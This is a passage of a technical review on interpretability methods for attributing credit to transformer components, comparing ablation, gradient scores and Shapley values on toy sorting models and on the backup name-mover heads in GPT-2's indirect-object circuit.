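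A further test on the name task checked the gate labels. For AND gates, removing one edge into a component had a similar effect to removing two. For OR gates, removing one edge changed the output little. For ADDER gates, removing two edges did clearly more damage than removing one. The researchers also compared the ACDC gates with earlier descriptions of the same circuit. The inputs of an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads (heads that look for earlier occurrences of a pattern) feeding one later head. AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

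These results support the idea that one-directional searches miss interchangeable paths, but the edge labels are less reliable than the logic suggests. An ADDER edge looks like an AND or OR edge if one search keeps more edges than the other, so Chen and colleagues assume that the two searches are comparable when both keep the same number. The share of OR edges also depends on the method. ACDC finds roughly equal numbers of all three kinds, while EAP and EdgePruning find far fewer OR edges. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the combined circuits reproduce the model's behaviour no better than the noising circuits, and regard their contribution as largely theoretical.

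Partial backup fits none of the three gates. With $r=0.5$, the primary scores 0.5 under noising and 1 when it joins first. Both scores exceed a threshold of 0.2, so both searches keep the primary and it counts as an ADDER edge. If the backup also writes in the clean run, the backup scores 0 under noising and 0.5 when it joins first. It therefore counts as an OR edge, but its OR gate has no second member.

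## Small transformers that sort and reverse numbers

Unlike the coalition values in the games above, those in a trained network aren't known in advance and have to be measured. In a small network, an experimenter can ablate every component in turn and compare the results with a gradient score. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, did this with transformers trained from scratch to reverse or sort a list of integers. Each model has 20 components, consisting of four attention heads and an MLP in each of four layers. Ye trained ten models per task from different random seeds and dropped one reversal model that never reached a usable accuracy.

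The training lists had three to seven numbers, and the test lists had eight to eleven. An answer counted as correct only if the whole list was right. For each seed, Ye picked a test length at which the intact model should get between 20% and 75% of lists right, so that the effects of ablation would be visible.

The ablation score is the loss of accuracy when Ye replaces one component's output with its mean, or with zero. The gradient score is the average size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the component's own weights, over 50 batches of test lists:

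$$G_i=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_i}}\,\big\lVert\nabla_{W_i}\mathcal L_b\big\rVert_F.$$

Here $\mathcal L_b$ is the cross-entropy loss on batch $b$ (the average negative log probability the model gives the right token), $N_i$ is the number of weights, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score covers only weights that affect what a component writes, such as a head's value weights, not those that determine where a head attends. *Optimal Hydra* (2026) uses a score of this kind, based on the squared gradients of value weights, to select attention heads in federated learning, where several clients train models on their own data.

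### Where the two rankings part

Ye compares the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Under mean ablation, the correlation averaged 0.72 on reversal (standard deviation 0.08 across seeds) and 0.27 on sorting (standard deviation 0.24), where individual seeds ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Zero ablation gave nearly the same averages, 0.73 and 0.34, so the choice of replacement value doesn't explain the difference between the tasks.

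Ye then ranks the components from lowest to highest on each score and subtracts the ablation rank from the gradient rank. A component with a difference of 6 or more is a "Gradient Bloat", and one with a difference of −6 or less is a "Hidden Hero". These definitions are looser than the labels suggest. Ye describes Bloats as having negligible causal impact, but a component with the largest gradient and the seventh-largest ablation effect counts as one.

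On sorting, the two classes sit in different layers. The table gives totals over ten seeds, so each layer has 40 heads.

| Layer | Hidden Heroes | Gradient Bloats | Mean gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 0.139 |
| 1 | 1 | 21 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.093 |
| 3 | 17 | 0 | 0.052 |

The pattern holds when Ye moves the threshold to 4 or 8. The architecture may explain part of it. Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021) report in *NormFormer* that gradients are much larger in early layers than in late ones when a transformer normalises the input of each sublayer, and larger in late layers when it normalises after each sublayer. Ye does not say which design the models use, but concludes that a layer's position affects the size of its gradients regardless of its causal importance. Dividing by $\sqrt{N_i}$ cannot correct for this, because all heads have the same number of weights.

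Depth can't be the whole explanation, because gradients also shrink in later layers on the reversal task, where the two rankings agree fairly well. Ye doesn't report the correlation within each layer, which would show how informative the gradient score is about individual heads, apart from the effect of depth.

Ye also says that the same heads keep their roles across seeds, but the evidence for this is weak. The last head of layer 3 was a Hero in seven of ten sorting models, and two heads of layer 1 were Bloats in six. However, the heads in a layer start out interchangeable, so a head's number has no meaning across seeds. Layer 1 also had 21 Bloats among its 40 heads across the ten models, so its average head would be a Bloat in about five of them anyway.

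### Why redundant heads get large gradients here

In the saturated OR game, attribution patching assigns zero credit to both heads. For Ye's redundant heads, the gradients instead look too large compared with the effect of ablating each head alone. Two features of the score account for most of the difference.

First, the loss never becomes completely flat. Suppose two heads read the same signal $u$ and write $w_1u$ and $w_2u$, and their sum $x$ is the logit difference between the only two possible answers. The loss is then $\ln(1+e^{-x})$, and its gradient with respect to either weight is

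$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w_i}=-\frac{u}{1+e^{x}}.$$

With $u=w_1=w_2=1$, the logit difference is 2 and each weight has a gradient of size 0.12. Ablating one head leaves a logit difference of 1, so the answer is still right. Both heads therefore have a positive gradient score, but ablating either one alone has zero effect on accuracy. If the loss were capped, as the output is in the OR game, the weight gradients would be zero too.

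Wrong answers widen the gap because they produce larger gradients. At $x=-2$ the gradient has size 0.88, about seven times its size at $x=2$. Ye's intact sorting models failed on 22% to 36% of test lists. Those lists can contribute much of the gradient, but an ablation can lower accuracy only on lists that the intact model sorted correctly.

Second, the size of a weight gradient does not measure how much the component contributes. The formula above depends on $w_1$ and $w_2$ only through their sum. If $w_1=2$ and $w_2=0$, the second head writes nothing, yet its gradient is 0.12, the same as the first head's. Attribution patching towards zero, which also accounts for how far each output moves, would credit the heads with 0.24 and 0. Ye's score is closer to a measure of which weights would change fastest with further training on longer lists. Ye acknowledges that the score measures sensitivity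 to parameter changes and defends it as a common pruning heuristic. The result is evidence against ranking components by weight gradients, but it does not test attribution patching or integrated gradients.

### Recalculating the "14 times" figure

Ye's main evidence for redundancy comes from ablating the Bloats of each sorting model one at a time and then all together. Averaged over seeds, ablating a single Bloat reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, and ablating all of them reduced it by 43.8. Ye divides the second number by the first and reports that the joint drop is 14 times what the individual results predict.

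The individual results predict more than 3.1 points, though. Four heads that cost 3.1 points each and did not overlap at all would together cost 12.4 points, which is already four times the mean single loss. To detect redundancy, one has to divide the joint loss by the sum of the single losses. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) computes this ratio for attention heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. For its group of ten heads, the ratio ranges from 0.96 to 1.48 depending on the type of sycophancy. (It applies the word "redundant" to ratios below 1, the reverse of the usage here.)

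Ye doesn't state how many heads each joint ablation removed. The layer table lists 35 Bloat heads across ten models, or 3.5 per model, and any MLP layers in the class would add to that. Elsewhere Ye describes a test that ablates only the top two components of each class, but the mean losses for four of the ten seeds don't fit two heads. All the intact accuracies and joint losses are whole percentages, which suggests that Ye measured accuracy in steps of one point. The mean of two such losses would then end in .0 or .5, and these four means don't. One of them, 3.6, would require at least five components.

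With 3.5 heads, the single losses sum to about 10.9 points, and the joint loss is about four times that sum. This estimate uses Ye's averages and ignores variation in the number of heads between seeds. The ratio would be about 7 with two heads and about 2.8 with five. As a rough check, the top-two test on sorting gave a loss of 25.4 points, which is also about four times the sum if those two heads had the average single loss of 3.1.

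Results vary widely across seeds. The last column below (arithmetic) gives the number of heads at which the losses would add up, with no redundancy.

| Seed | Intact accuracy | Mean single loss | Joint loss | Joint loss ÷ mean single loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 78% | 9.0 | 14 | 1.6 |
| 123 | 78% | 4.0 | 52 | 13 |
| 456 | 65% | 9.5 | 41 | 4.3 |
| 789 | 64% | 1.3 | 36 | 28 |
| 1010 | 66% | 2.5 | 61 | 24 |
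| 2020 | 67% | 3.6 | 53 | 15 |
| 3030 | 72% | −1.3 | 10 | none |
| 4040 | 73% | −0.5 | 73 | none |
| 5050 | 72% | 1.0 | 26 | 26 |
| 6060 | 72% | 2.7 | 72 | 27 |

Seed 42 shows no redundancy, because two heads at 9 points each would already add up to more than the joint loss of 14. Seed 456 shows little or none if four heads were involved. In the other eight seeds, the joint loss is larger than any plausible sum of the individual losses. Seeds 4040 and 6060 lost all their accuracy, so their joint losses could not have been any larger and may understate the overlap. The first two accuracies are above Ye's limit of 75%, and the paper does not explain why.

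The way Ye chose the Bloats probably inflates even the corrected ratio. Ye picked them partly because they ranked low on single ablation, so their mean single loss was bound to be small. If Ye used the same measurements to pick them and to compute that mean, chance errors would make it smaller still. Ye did not use the joint loss to pick them.

### Overlap without compensation

Ye concludes that the Bloats compensate for one another. The accuracy lost when they are removed together shows that they are redundant, but the redundancy may be passive, meaning that no head changes its output when another is removed. In the two-head example above, the heads' effects on the logits add, yet removing one head doesn't reduce accuracy, while removing both reduces it to chance.

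The same thing happens in much larger models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines how models answer questions about images that conflict with what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together changed a set of answers, 85.5% of which did not change when any one head was ablated on its own. Single ablations still reduced the logit margin of the learned answer, by 0.2 to 1.7 points in the cases reported. Measuring logit differences in Ye's sorting models would show how much of the factor of four comes from the all-or-nothing scoring of whole lists.

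*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains that a replacement value can conflict with the information the remaining components carry, and the model may then process the input in a way it never did in training. This is more likely when several heads are ablated at once. Comparing the results with ablations of random groups of heads would help separate general damage to the model from the loss of a shared function. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) includes such controls, matched to the groups it ablates, but Ye reports none. They would be hard to construct for these models, since one with three Bloats in a layer has only one other head in that layer.

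It is also unknown what the sorting heads compute. In one model, averaged over 20 lists, the attention of Ye's example Bloats was spread widely or went to uninformative tokens. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) tracked a simpler model, with one layer, two heads and no MLP, through training. At first, both heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later, each head copied separate ranges or, when the numbers in the lists were close together, one head began suppressing the other's copying.

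Overlapping ranges would produce passive redundancy, because either head could copy a number in the overlap, whereas separate ranges would make each head necessary for its own numbers. Ye set a target of only 90% training accuracy, so training of the sorting models may have stopped while their heads' ranges still overlapped, but nobody has checked this.

### Individual and collective need

Shapley values would give the Bloats more credit than single ablation does. In a game whose only players are the $k$ heads that Ye ablated together, with all other components active, the efficiency axiom requires the heads' Shapley values to add up to the joint loss. Their mean is therefore $43.8/k$, however the heads interact. With $k=3.5$ this is about 12.5 points, compared with a mean single-ablation effect of 3.1. Ye did not compute Shapley values, and a game among all 20 components could give different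 ones because it would also include coalitions that lack some of the other components.

On this reading, the Bloats' high gradient ranks are partly correct. In the sorting tests that removed two heads from one class, ablating Bloats lowered performance by 25.4 points and ablating Heroes lowered it by 13.9. Dividing each loss by two gives mean Shapley values of 12.7 and about 7 in the two separate games. If one pair had to be removed, following the gradient and removing the Heroes would have done less damage on average. The standard deviations, 23.2 points for the Bloats and 9.4 for the Heroes, are too large for this to hold in every model.

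The order is reversed on the reversal task, where ablating Heroes caused a drop of 36.4 points and ablating Bloats a drop of 10.1. Ye's abstract cites the 36.4 as evidence that gradients are misleading, but omits that it comes from the task on which the gradient ranking did well overall. A large weight gradient is therefore not a reliable sign that the model needs a group of heads collectively, either. Ablating a single head directly tests whether the model can do without it, and on sorting the gradient score is a poor substitute for that test.

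These findings come from one preprint about toy tasks, and Ye leaves open whether the layer pattern exists in pretrained language models such as GPT-2. Older work on larger networks suggests that a gradient score can be a better guide than single ablation when many heads are removed at once. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) first removed heads one at a time from a translation model. In one part of the model, removing a head significantly changed translation quality for only 8 of the 96 heads, and four of those eight removals improved it.

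They then removed heads cumulatively, starting with the lowest-scoring, from this translation model and BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Ordering the heads by a gradient score preserved performance better than ordering them by the effect of ablating each one alone. With the gradient ordering, they could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without a noticeable loss, after which performance fell sharply.

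Ye cites Michel and colleagues' work as a precedent for gradient magnitude, but their score is different. For each example, they multiply the head's output by the gradient with respect to that output and take the absolute value. This amounts to attribution patching towards zero, without the sign. They also normalise the scores within each layer, which removes the depth effect that may explain much of Ye's layer pattern.

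## The name-mover heads of GPT-2 and their backups

Nobody knows what the redundant heads in Ye's sorting models compute, so it is hard to say which of them deserve credit. GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, is better documented. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified the heads that do one job in the intact model and eight others that take over when those heads are removed. Researchers can check a scoring method against these known backups.

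### The task and the circuit

The task, indirect object identification, is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56.

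A model can solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. The paper describes a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads that roughly follows this procedure. Some of these heads detect the repeated name. Four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (S stands for subject) carry that information to the last position, where it steers later heads away from the repeated name. Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

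The researchers found the name movers with path patching. This technique replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt, but only along chosen routes through the network. Here the other prompt had three unrelated names, and the routes led from a head to the final logits without passing through any other head. The three heads that raised the logit difference most were 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero). Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lowered it, and the researchers call them negative name movers.

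To check for copies they had missed, they knocked out all three name movers at once, replacing each output with its average over prompts with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching with the name movers still knocked out. Heads that had contributed slightly before now contributed the most. The negative name movers reduced the logit difference less than before, and one of them, 10.7, now increased it. They used the term "backup name movers" for the eight heads that had an effect above 2% and no other role in the circuit: 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9.

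This list of eight backup heads is a rough standard, and Wang and colleagues call the choice of eight arbitrary. Four of the heads behave like ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours the wrong name, and 9.7 attends to the repeated name and lowers its logit. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are too early in the network to respond to the loss of the three name movers.

The intact model's behaviour gives no reason to include the backups in the circuit. A smaller circuit without them and without the negative name movers matches the intact logit difference to within 0.1, while the full 26-head circuit differs from it by 0.46. The paper therefore also tests for completeness, which requires that the circuit and the whole model respond alike to the same knockouts. The full circuit failed the hardest version of this test, in which a greedy search found sets of heads whose knockout left the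 circuit's and the model's logit differences up to 3.09 apart.

### What replaces the lost contribution

Gong and colleagues used this circuit to develop conditional co-ablation, a method for finding backups. They treated the three name movers as the primaries and set their outputs to zero. This lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 on their prompts, which follow a single template. They also measured how much each group of heads contributes directly to the logit difference.

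| Heads | Direct contribution, intact model | Direct contribution, primaries ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three primaries | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups' contribution roughly triples, a gain of 1.11. The other 133 heads gain slightly more, about 1.2, so the documented backups supply just under half of what the heads restore. Some of that 1.2 must come from the negative name movers, which Wang's team had already seen weaken. Gong and colleagues do not split the figure by head, so it is unclear how much comes from this weakening and how much from further backup.

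### Measuring growth in a head's effect

Conditional co-ablation starts from a set of primaries $P$ that the researcher has to supply. It then asks which other heads matter more once $P$ is gone. Let $z_M$ be the vector of logits when the heads in $M$ are ablated (the subscript lists the ablated heads, not the active ones). For each candidate $u$, the method measures two changes:

$$\delta_u = z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}},\qquad \delta_{u|P}=z_P-z_{P\cup\{u\}}.$$

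The first is the effect of ablating $u$ in the intact model, and the second is its effect when the primaries are already missing. The score is the growth in size from one to the other:

$$\mathrm{score}(u)=\mathcal E(\delta_{u|P})-\mathcal E(\delta_u),\qquad \mathcal E(\delta)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_k p_k(\delta_k-\bar\delta)^2\Big].$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $k$, $\bar\delta$ is the average of the $\delta_k$ weighted by those probabilities, and the expectation is over prompts. The size is thus the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by token probability. It is zero when every logit rises by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The method needs no correct answer and no gradient. With 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, it takes 283 runs over the prompts, in addition to the intact run.

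Subtracting the first effect removes any importance the head already had. For example, an S-inhibition head may have a large effect in both states and still score near zero.

The change in effect has an exact expression in terms of the interactions defined earlier. The effect of ablating $u$ after $P$ is the joint effect of $P\cup\{u\}$ minus the effect of $P$. Each of these is the sum of the interactions of all subsets of the ablated heads. Subsets without $u$ appear in both sums and cancel, which leaves

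$$\delta_{u|P}-\delta_u=\sum_{\varnothing\neq R\subseteq P}I_{R\cup\{u\}}.$$

With three primaries, there are seven interaction terms that include the backup: three pairs, three triples and one set of four. Conditioning on the primaries counts each term in full, whereas the Shapley value divides each by the number of heads involved. Suppose the backup can replace the primaries so completely that the model loses 1 logit only when all four heads are removed. The four-way interaction is then 1 and all the others are zero, so the backup gets 1 from conditioning on the primaries and 1/4 from the Shapley value.

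Conditioning also has a gap, because the sum includes interactions between $u$ and the primaries but omits those that also involve another backup. If two backups can each restore everything, ablating just one of them after the primaries changes nothing, because the other compensates. Both would score zero, so the original problem would recur among the backups. The Shapley value would still give each of them some credit. This overlap looks mild in GPT-2. Once the primaries are ablated, ablating a single backup causes an average drop of 0.102, or 0.82 summed over the eight heads, compared with 1.02 when all eight are ablated together.

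The score also differs from the identity because it compares the sizes of two effects instead of measuring the size of the change between them. In one dimension, suppose ablating a head has an effect of −0.3 in the intact model and 0.2 without the primary heads. The effect has changed by 0.5, but its square has fallen from 0.09 to 0.04, so the head gets a negative score. The method is meant to detect heads that become more influential, and it can miss heads whose effect reverses.

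### Why scores from the intact model can fail

The impossibility proof for intact-model scores rests on a very small model. A variable $q$ is 1 while the primaries are present and 0 when they are gone. A backup $b$ and an irrelevant head $n$ both have activation 1. The logits are

$$z=z_{\text{base}}+\big[q+(1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w,$$

where $a_b$ is the activation of $b$ and $w$ is the direction in which the primaries push the logits. The activation of $n$ does not occur in the formula.

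In the intact model $q=1$, so the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Ablating either $b$ or $n$ does nothing, and the derivative with respect to either activation is zero. With the primaries removed, $q=0$ and the bracket equals $a_b$, so the backup supplies the whole of $w$. Ablating $b$ now removes that contribution, while ablating $n$ still has no effect, so the two heads can be distinguished only when the primaries are removed.

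The proof covers scores computed for one head at a time. The intact model can still hold traces of its backups, and Gong and colleagues report two. Heads are likely to be backups if their output size rises and falls with that of the primaries across prompts, or if they attend from the last position to the right name. Both measures found the documented backups about as well as the new score did, but the first also requires a researcher to name the primaries, and the second relies on knowing how name movers work.

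### Finding the eight backups

The main experiment ranks the 141 candidate heads by each score and checks how high the eight backups rank. The results are reported as ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Score | Intact model | Primaries ablated | Growth between the two |
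|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Attribution patching (AtP) | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP* GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |
| Integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | 0.581 | not reported | not reported |

GradDrop is the correction for self-repair that Kramár and colleagues added to attribution patching. It had the best score on the intact model, 0.665, while conditional co-ablation scored 0.941.

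The last column matters more than the differences between methods, because comparing two states of the network reveals the backups. Subtracting the gradient score in the first state from the score in the second works almost as well as ablation. Gradients also take less compute, and plain attribution patching already reaches 0.911, but it requires the right and wrong names.

The low figure for integrated gradients, 0.581, comes from a version that scales the heads of one layer at a time and recomputes the other layers as usual. While it scales layer 10, the primaries 9.6 and 9.9 still work at full strength, and while it scales layer 11, all three primaries do. A path that scales all the heads down together could in principle weaken the primaries and so expose the backups, but 0.581 is little evidence of how such a path would perform.

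One of the paper's side experiments suggests how such a path might behave. The researchers turned the primaries down in steps of a quarter. The average damage from ablating one backup rose almost exactly linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, while random heads showed no such rise. In the two-component model with dials, a linear response makes integrated gradients and Shapley values equal. If individual backups respond as linearly as their average does, the two methods should roughly agree on this circuit when the path includes all the heads.

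Several things make the gap between 0.603 and 0.941 less clear-cut than it looks:

- Replacing outputs with their averages instead of zeros raises single ablation to 0.753 and the new score to 0.974. Zero ablation, which the headline comparison uses, was the least favourable of four replacement rules for both.
- There are only eight backups to find. The 95% interval for AtP* GradDrop runs from 0.471 to 0.828, and for the new score from 0.885 to 0.986.
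- The top of the ranking is mixed. Four of the first eight heads are documented backups, and six of the first twenty.

The list of backups also favors any method that removes the name movers, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effects after knocking out the name movers. A score that copies their procedure by measuring the growth in a head's direct contribution does even better, at 0.971.

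Gong and colleagues answer this with a second list, made without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and copy it, and kept five that contribute little in the intact model. Three of the five are on the original list. Conditional co-ablation scores 0.983 at finding the five heads, and single ablation scores 0.444. The 0.983 is good evidence that conditional co-ablation does more than reproduce the procedure behind the original list. The 0.444 is less informative, because heads chosen for contributing little will tend to have small single-ablation effects.

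### Does it matter which heads are removed?

If any large enough disturbance activated the same heads, the method would reveal little about these primaries. The researchers therefore searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real primaries in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. With these sets in place of the primaries, the ranking scored 0.40 on average at identifying the backups, slightly worse than chance. Removing S-inhibition heads gave a score of 0.688.

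The researcher doesn't need to know all the primaries. Supplying one gave 0.94, and supplying two gave 0.97. Including unrelated heads did more harm than leaving out primaries. Adding one unrelated head to the true primaries gave 0.92, and adding four gave 0.74.

The new score still reached 0.909 when only heads in the last three layers, which contain all eight backups, were compared, so depth alone does not explain its success. Single ablation reached 0.691 on the same heads. LayerNorm rescaling does not explain the result either, although Rushing and Nanda had found that it accounts for part of self-repair. Holding the rescaling factors at their intact values raised the new score's figure from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero, so rescaling is mostly noise for identifying backups.

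### The freezing test

A head may become more important without having caused the recovery. To test whether a set of heads caused it, Gong and colleagues ablated the primary name-mover heads and held the heads in the set at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond to the ablation. The further fall in the logit difference measures how much their response contributed to the recovery.

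Freezing the eight documented backups caused a drop of 0.57, about half the 1.11 by which their direct contribution had grown. Later heads may have compensated for the freezing, and part of the growth may have come from rescaling, which freezing doesn't prevent. Freezing the top eight heads in the new ranking caused a drop of 0.90, and freezing eight random heads caused a drop of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

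These numbers show that the selected heads do some of the repair, but the test cannot distinguish backups from other heads. The top eight heads chosen by AtP* GradDrop include no documented backups, yet freezing them still caused a drop of 1.36. The paper acknowledges this limitation and adds two tests that compare whole circuits.

In the first test, the researchers kept only a circuit's heads active and measured how much the circuit's response to losing the primary heads differed from the whole model's. The gap was 0.47 for the circuit without backups, 0.30 with the documented backups and 0.24 with the top eight heads of the new ranking. Choosing heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting anything, did better, with a gap of 0.18, although it finds only one of the eight backups.

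The second test removed the primaries together with eight selected heads and compared the result with removing the primaries and the documented backups. Gong and colleagues describe the match for their own selection as close, but the logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, which is about as much as the documented backups contribute once the primaries are gone (1.02). The average gap for random selections was 1.24. The match was better on the full output distribution, where the divergence from the documented knockout was 0.17 for their selection and 0.47 for random heads.

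### Weaker results beyond this circuit

No other circuit has a comparable list of backups, so the paper uses the freezing test as a substitute. After removing a set of primary heads, the researchers froze each candidate head on its own and measured how much this hurt performance. They then compared the resulting ranking of heads with the ranking from conditional co-ablation. They did this for four kinds of primary heads, with three prompt templates for each, and used separate prompts for the co-ablation score and the freezing test.

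The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.201). It was 0.204 for the name movers (whose backups the method had found so well), 0.193 for induction heads, 0.066 for S-inhibition heads and 0.030 for heads that detect duplicate tokens. The score therefore gives some information about which heads repair the damage, but researchers could not use it to predict how much a given head contributes.

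A test on eight other models, from Pythia 160M to Llama 3.1 8B, measured how well they continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. After removing four induction heads, the researchers removed ten more heads that each method had picked. Removing the heads picked by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing random heads in all eight models, on average 6.7 times as much. Without Qwen2.5 7B, where the factor was 22, the average is about 3.6. AtP* GradDrop, computed only on the intact model, averaged 6.9, and plain single ablation beat conditional co-ablation in three of the eight models. Removing any head that matters for repetition does damage in this test, whether or not the head is a backup, so the results do not show that the advantage seen in GPT-2 small carries over to other models.

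### The missing Shapley comparison

Gong and colleagues mention *Neuron Shapley* as related work but do not run it, and they report no Shapley values in their main comparison or appendices. No published study appears to have computed Shapley values for the eight backups and checked whether those heads stand out.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, came closest. They measured the logit difference for all 1,024 coalitions of ten heads from the circuit, including the three name movers but none of the backups. For each head, they report the smallest and largest marginal contribution and what the head adds when the other nine are ablated. They do not report the average, which could be calculated from the coalition values without running the model again.

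Since the Shapley value is a weighted average of marginal contributions, it lies between the smallest and the largest. That range is −1.21 to 0.19 for head 9.6, −0.27 to 0.53 for 9.9, and −0.25 to 0.78 for 10.0 (calculated from Aghilar and colleagues' table). Each range includes zero, so it does not determine whether the head's Shapley value is positive. Some contributions may be negative because some coalitions lack the S-inhibition heads, and a name mover may then copy the wrong name. Aghilar and colleagues take the large negative figure for 9.6 as a sign of backup behaviour, but 9.6 is a primary name mover in the original circuit. An appendix extends their decomposition to all 26 heads of the circuit.

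Other papers apply similar tools to GPT-2 for different purposes. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) searches for the same circuit and computes exact Shapley values, but its players are the three inputs of a single attention head (query, key and value). *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores GPT-2's heads with a Shapley formula truncated after the pairwise terms. Its value function is the entropy of where the heads attend, so it does not measure performance on any task. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) includes five of the documented backups among its candidates, but it looks for the smallest set of heads sufficient for the behaviour and finds three S-inhibition heads.

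The published numbers do allow a Shapley calculation with two players, the primaries as one group and the backups as the other. All other heads stay active. Ablating the primaries costs 0.28, ablating the backups costs 0.30, and ablating both costs 1.30. The Shapley values (arithmetic) are

$$\phi_{\text{primaries}}=\tfrac12\big[0.28+(1.30-0.30)\big]=0.64,\qquad \phi_{\text{backups}}=\tfrac12\big[0.30+(1.30-0.28)\big]=0.66.$$

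The separate effects of ablating each group add up to 0.58, compared with 1.30 for ablating both together. The remaining 0.72 is the interaction between the groups, and averaging gives half of it to each. This more than doubles the primaries' score, but the backups still get slightly more credit, even though the primaries contribute 2.52 directly in the intact model and the backups 0.57. Measuring the backups with the primaries already ablated would raise their effect from 0.30 to 1.02, an increase equal to the whole interaction.

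Treating the eleven heads as separate players would give values that also add up to 1.30, an average of 0.12 per head, compared with an average single-ablation effect of 0.06. The backups would still not be easy to find. Removing the S-inhibition heads has an effect of 1.31, or about 0.33 per head even if four heads share it equally. A ranking by Shapley value would probably place them well above most of the backups, because it measures how much a head matters overall, not how much more it matters once the primaries are removed.

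## What an average over coalitions hides in the same GPT-2 circuit

A head with a Shapley value of 0.6 may add about 0.6 logits whichever other components are active, or it may add 1.2 logits in half the cases and nothing in the rest. The average alone does not show which. Two papers from 2026 measured heads of the indirect-object circuit in more than one state of the network, so one can average the effects they report and compare each average with the individual effects.

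### The same head in an intact and a corrupted run

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, split the effect that activation patching measures into two parts. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts, each with an ordinary prompt for the task and one that has the same template but three unrelated names, so no name repeats.

They tested every head by noising (corrupting it in the ordinary run) and by denoising (restoring it in the three-name run). They call the denoising effect the pure effect because everything that bypasses the head stays corrupted.

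The two unaltered runs and the two patched ones are the four coalitions of a two-player game. One player is the head $M$. The other, $R$, is everything that reaches the later layers without passing through $M$. A player is active when it carries what it computed on the ordinary prompt:

$$\text{pure}=v(\{M\})-v(\varnothing),\qquad \text{noising}=v(\{M,R\})-v(\{R\}).$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the interaction as the noising effect minus the pure effect. This equals $-I_{\{M,R\}}$, where $I_{\{M,R\}}$ is the interaction defined earlier from ablation losses, so a negative value here means the head and the rest of the model overlap. The head's Shapley value in this game is the mean of the two effects.

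Name mover 9.9 has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads, 2.575, but its noising effect is only 0.294, which ranks twelfth. The mean of the two is about 1.43. The table repeats this calculation for five more heads, with the calculated values in the last column.

| Head | Role | Pure effect | Noising effect | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | 1.43 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 0.378 | 0.60 |
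| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 0.60 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 0.127 | 0.505 | 0.32 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | 0.31 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | −1.43 |

Heads 10.0 and 8.6 have the same mean for opposite reasons. Head 10.0 adds more when the rest of the model is corrupted, as in the OR game, because other heads can supply the name when the model is intact. Head 8.6 adds nothing by itself, as in the AND game, because a three-name prompt has no repeated name for it to steer later heads away from.

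For 9.6, the average combines effects of opposite sign. Patching its saved output into a corrupted run improves the logit difference by more than one logit, yet ablating the head in the intact model also improves it, by almost half a logit. Since 9.6 writes towards the right name, the later components must more than make up for its loss. The mean of 0.31 correctly suggests that the head can help, but it is a poor prediction of the effect of removing the head from the intact model.

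These means come from a separate game for each head, so they do not add up to a common total. Each effect is also an average over prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompts is larger than its mean, so a head's effect varies between prompts as well as between states.

### Why the corrupted prompt matters

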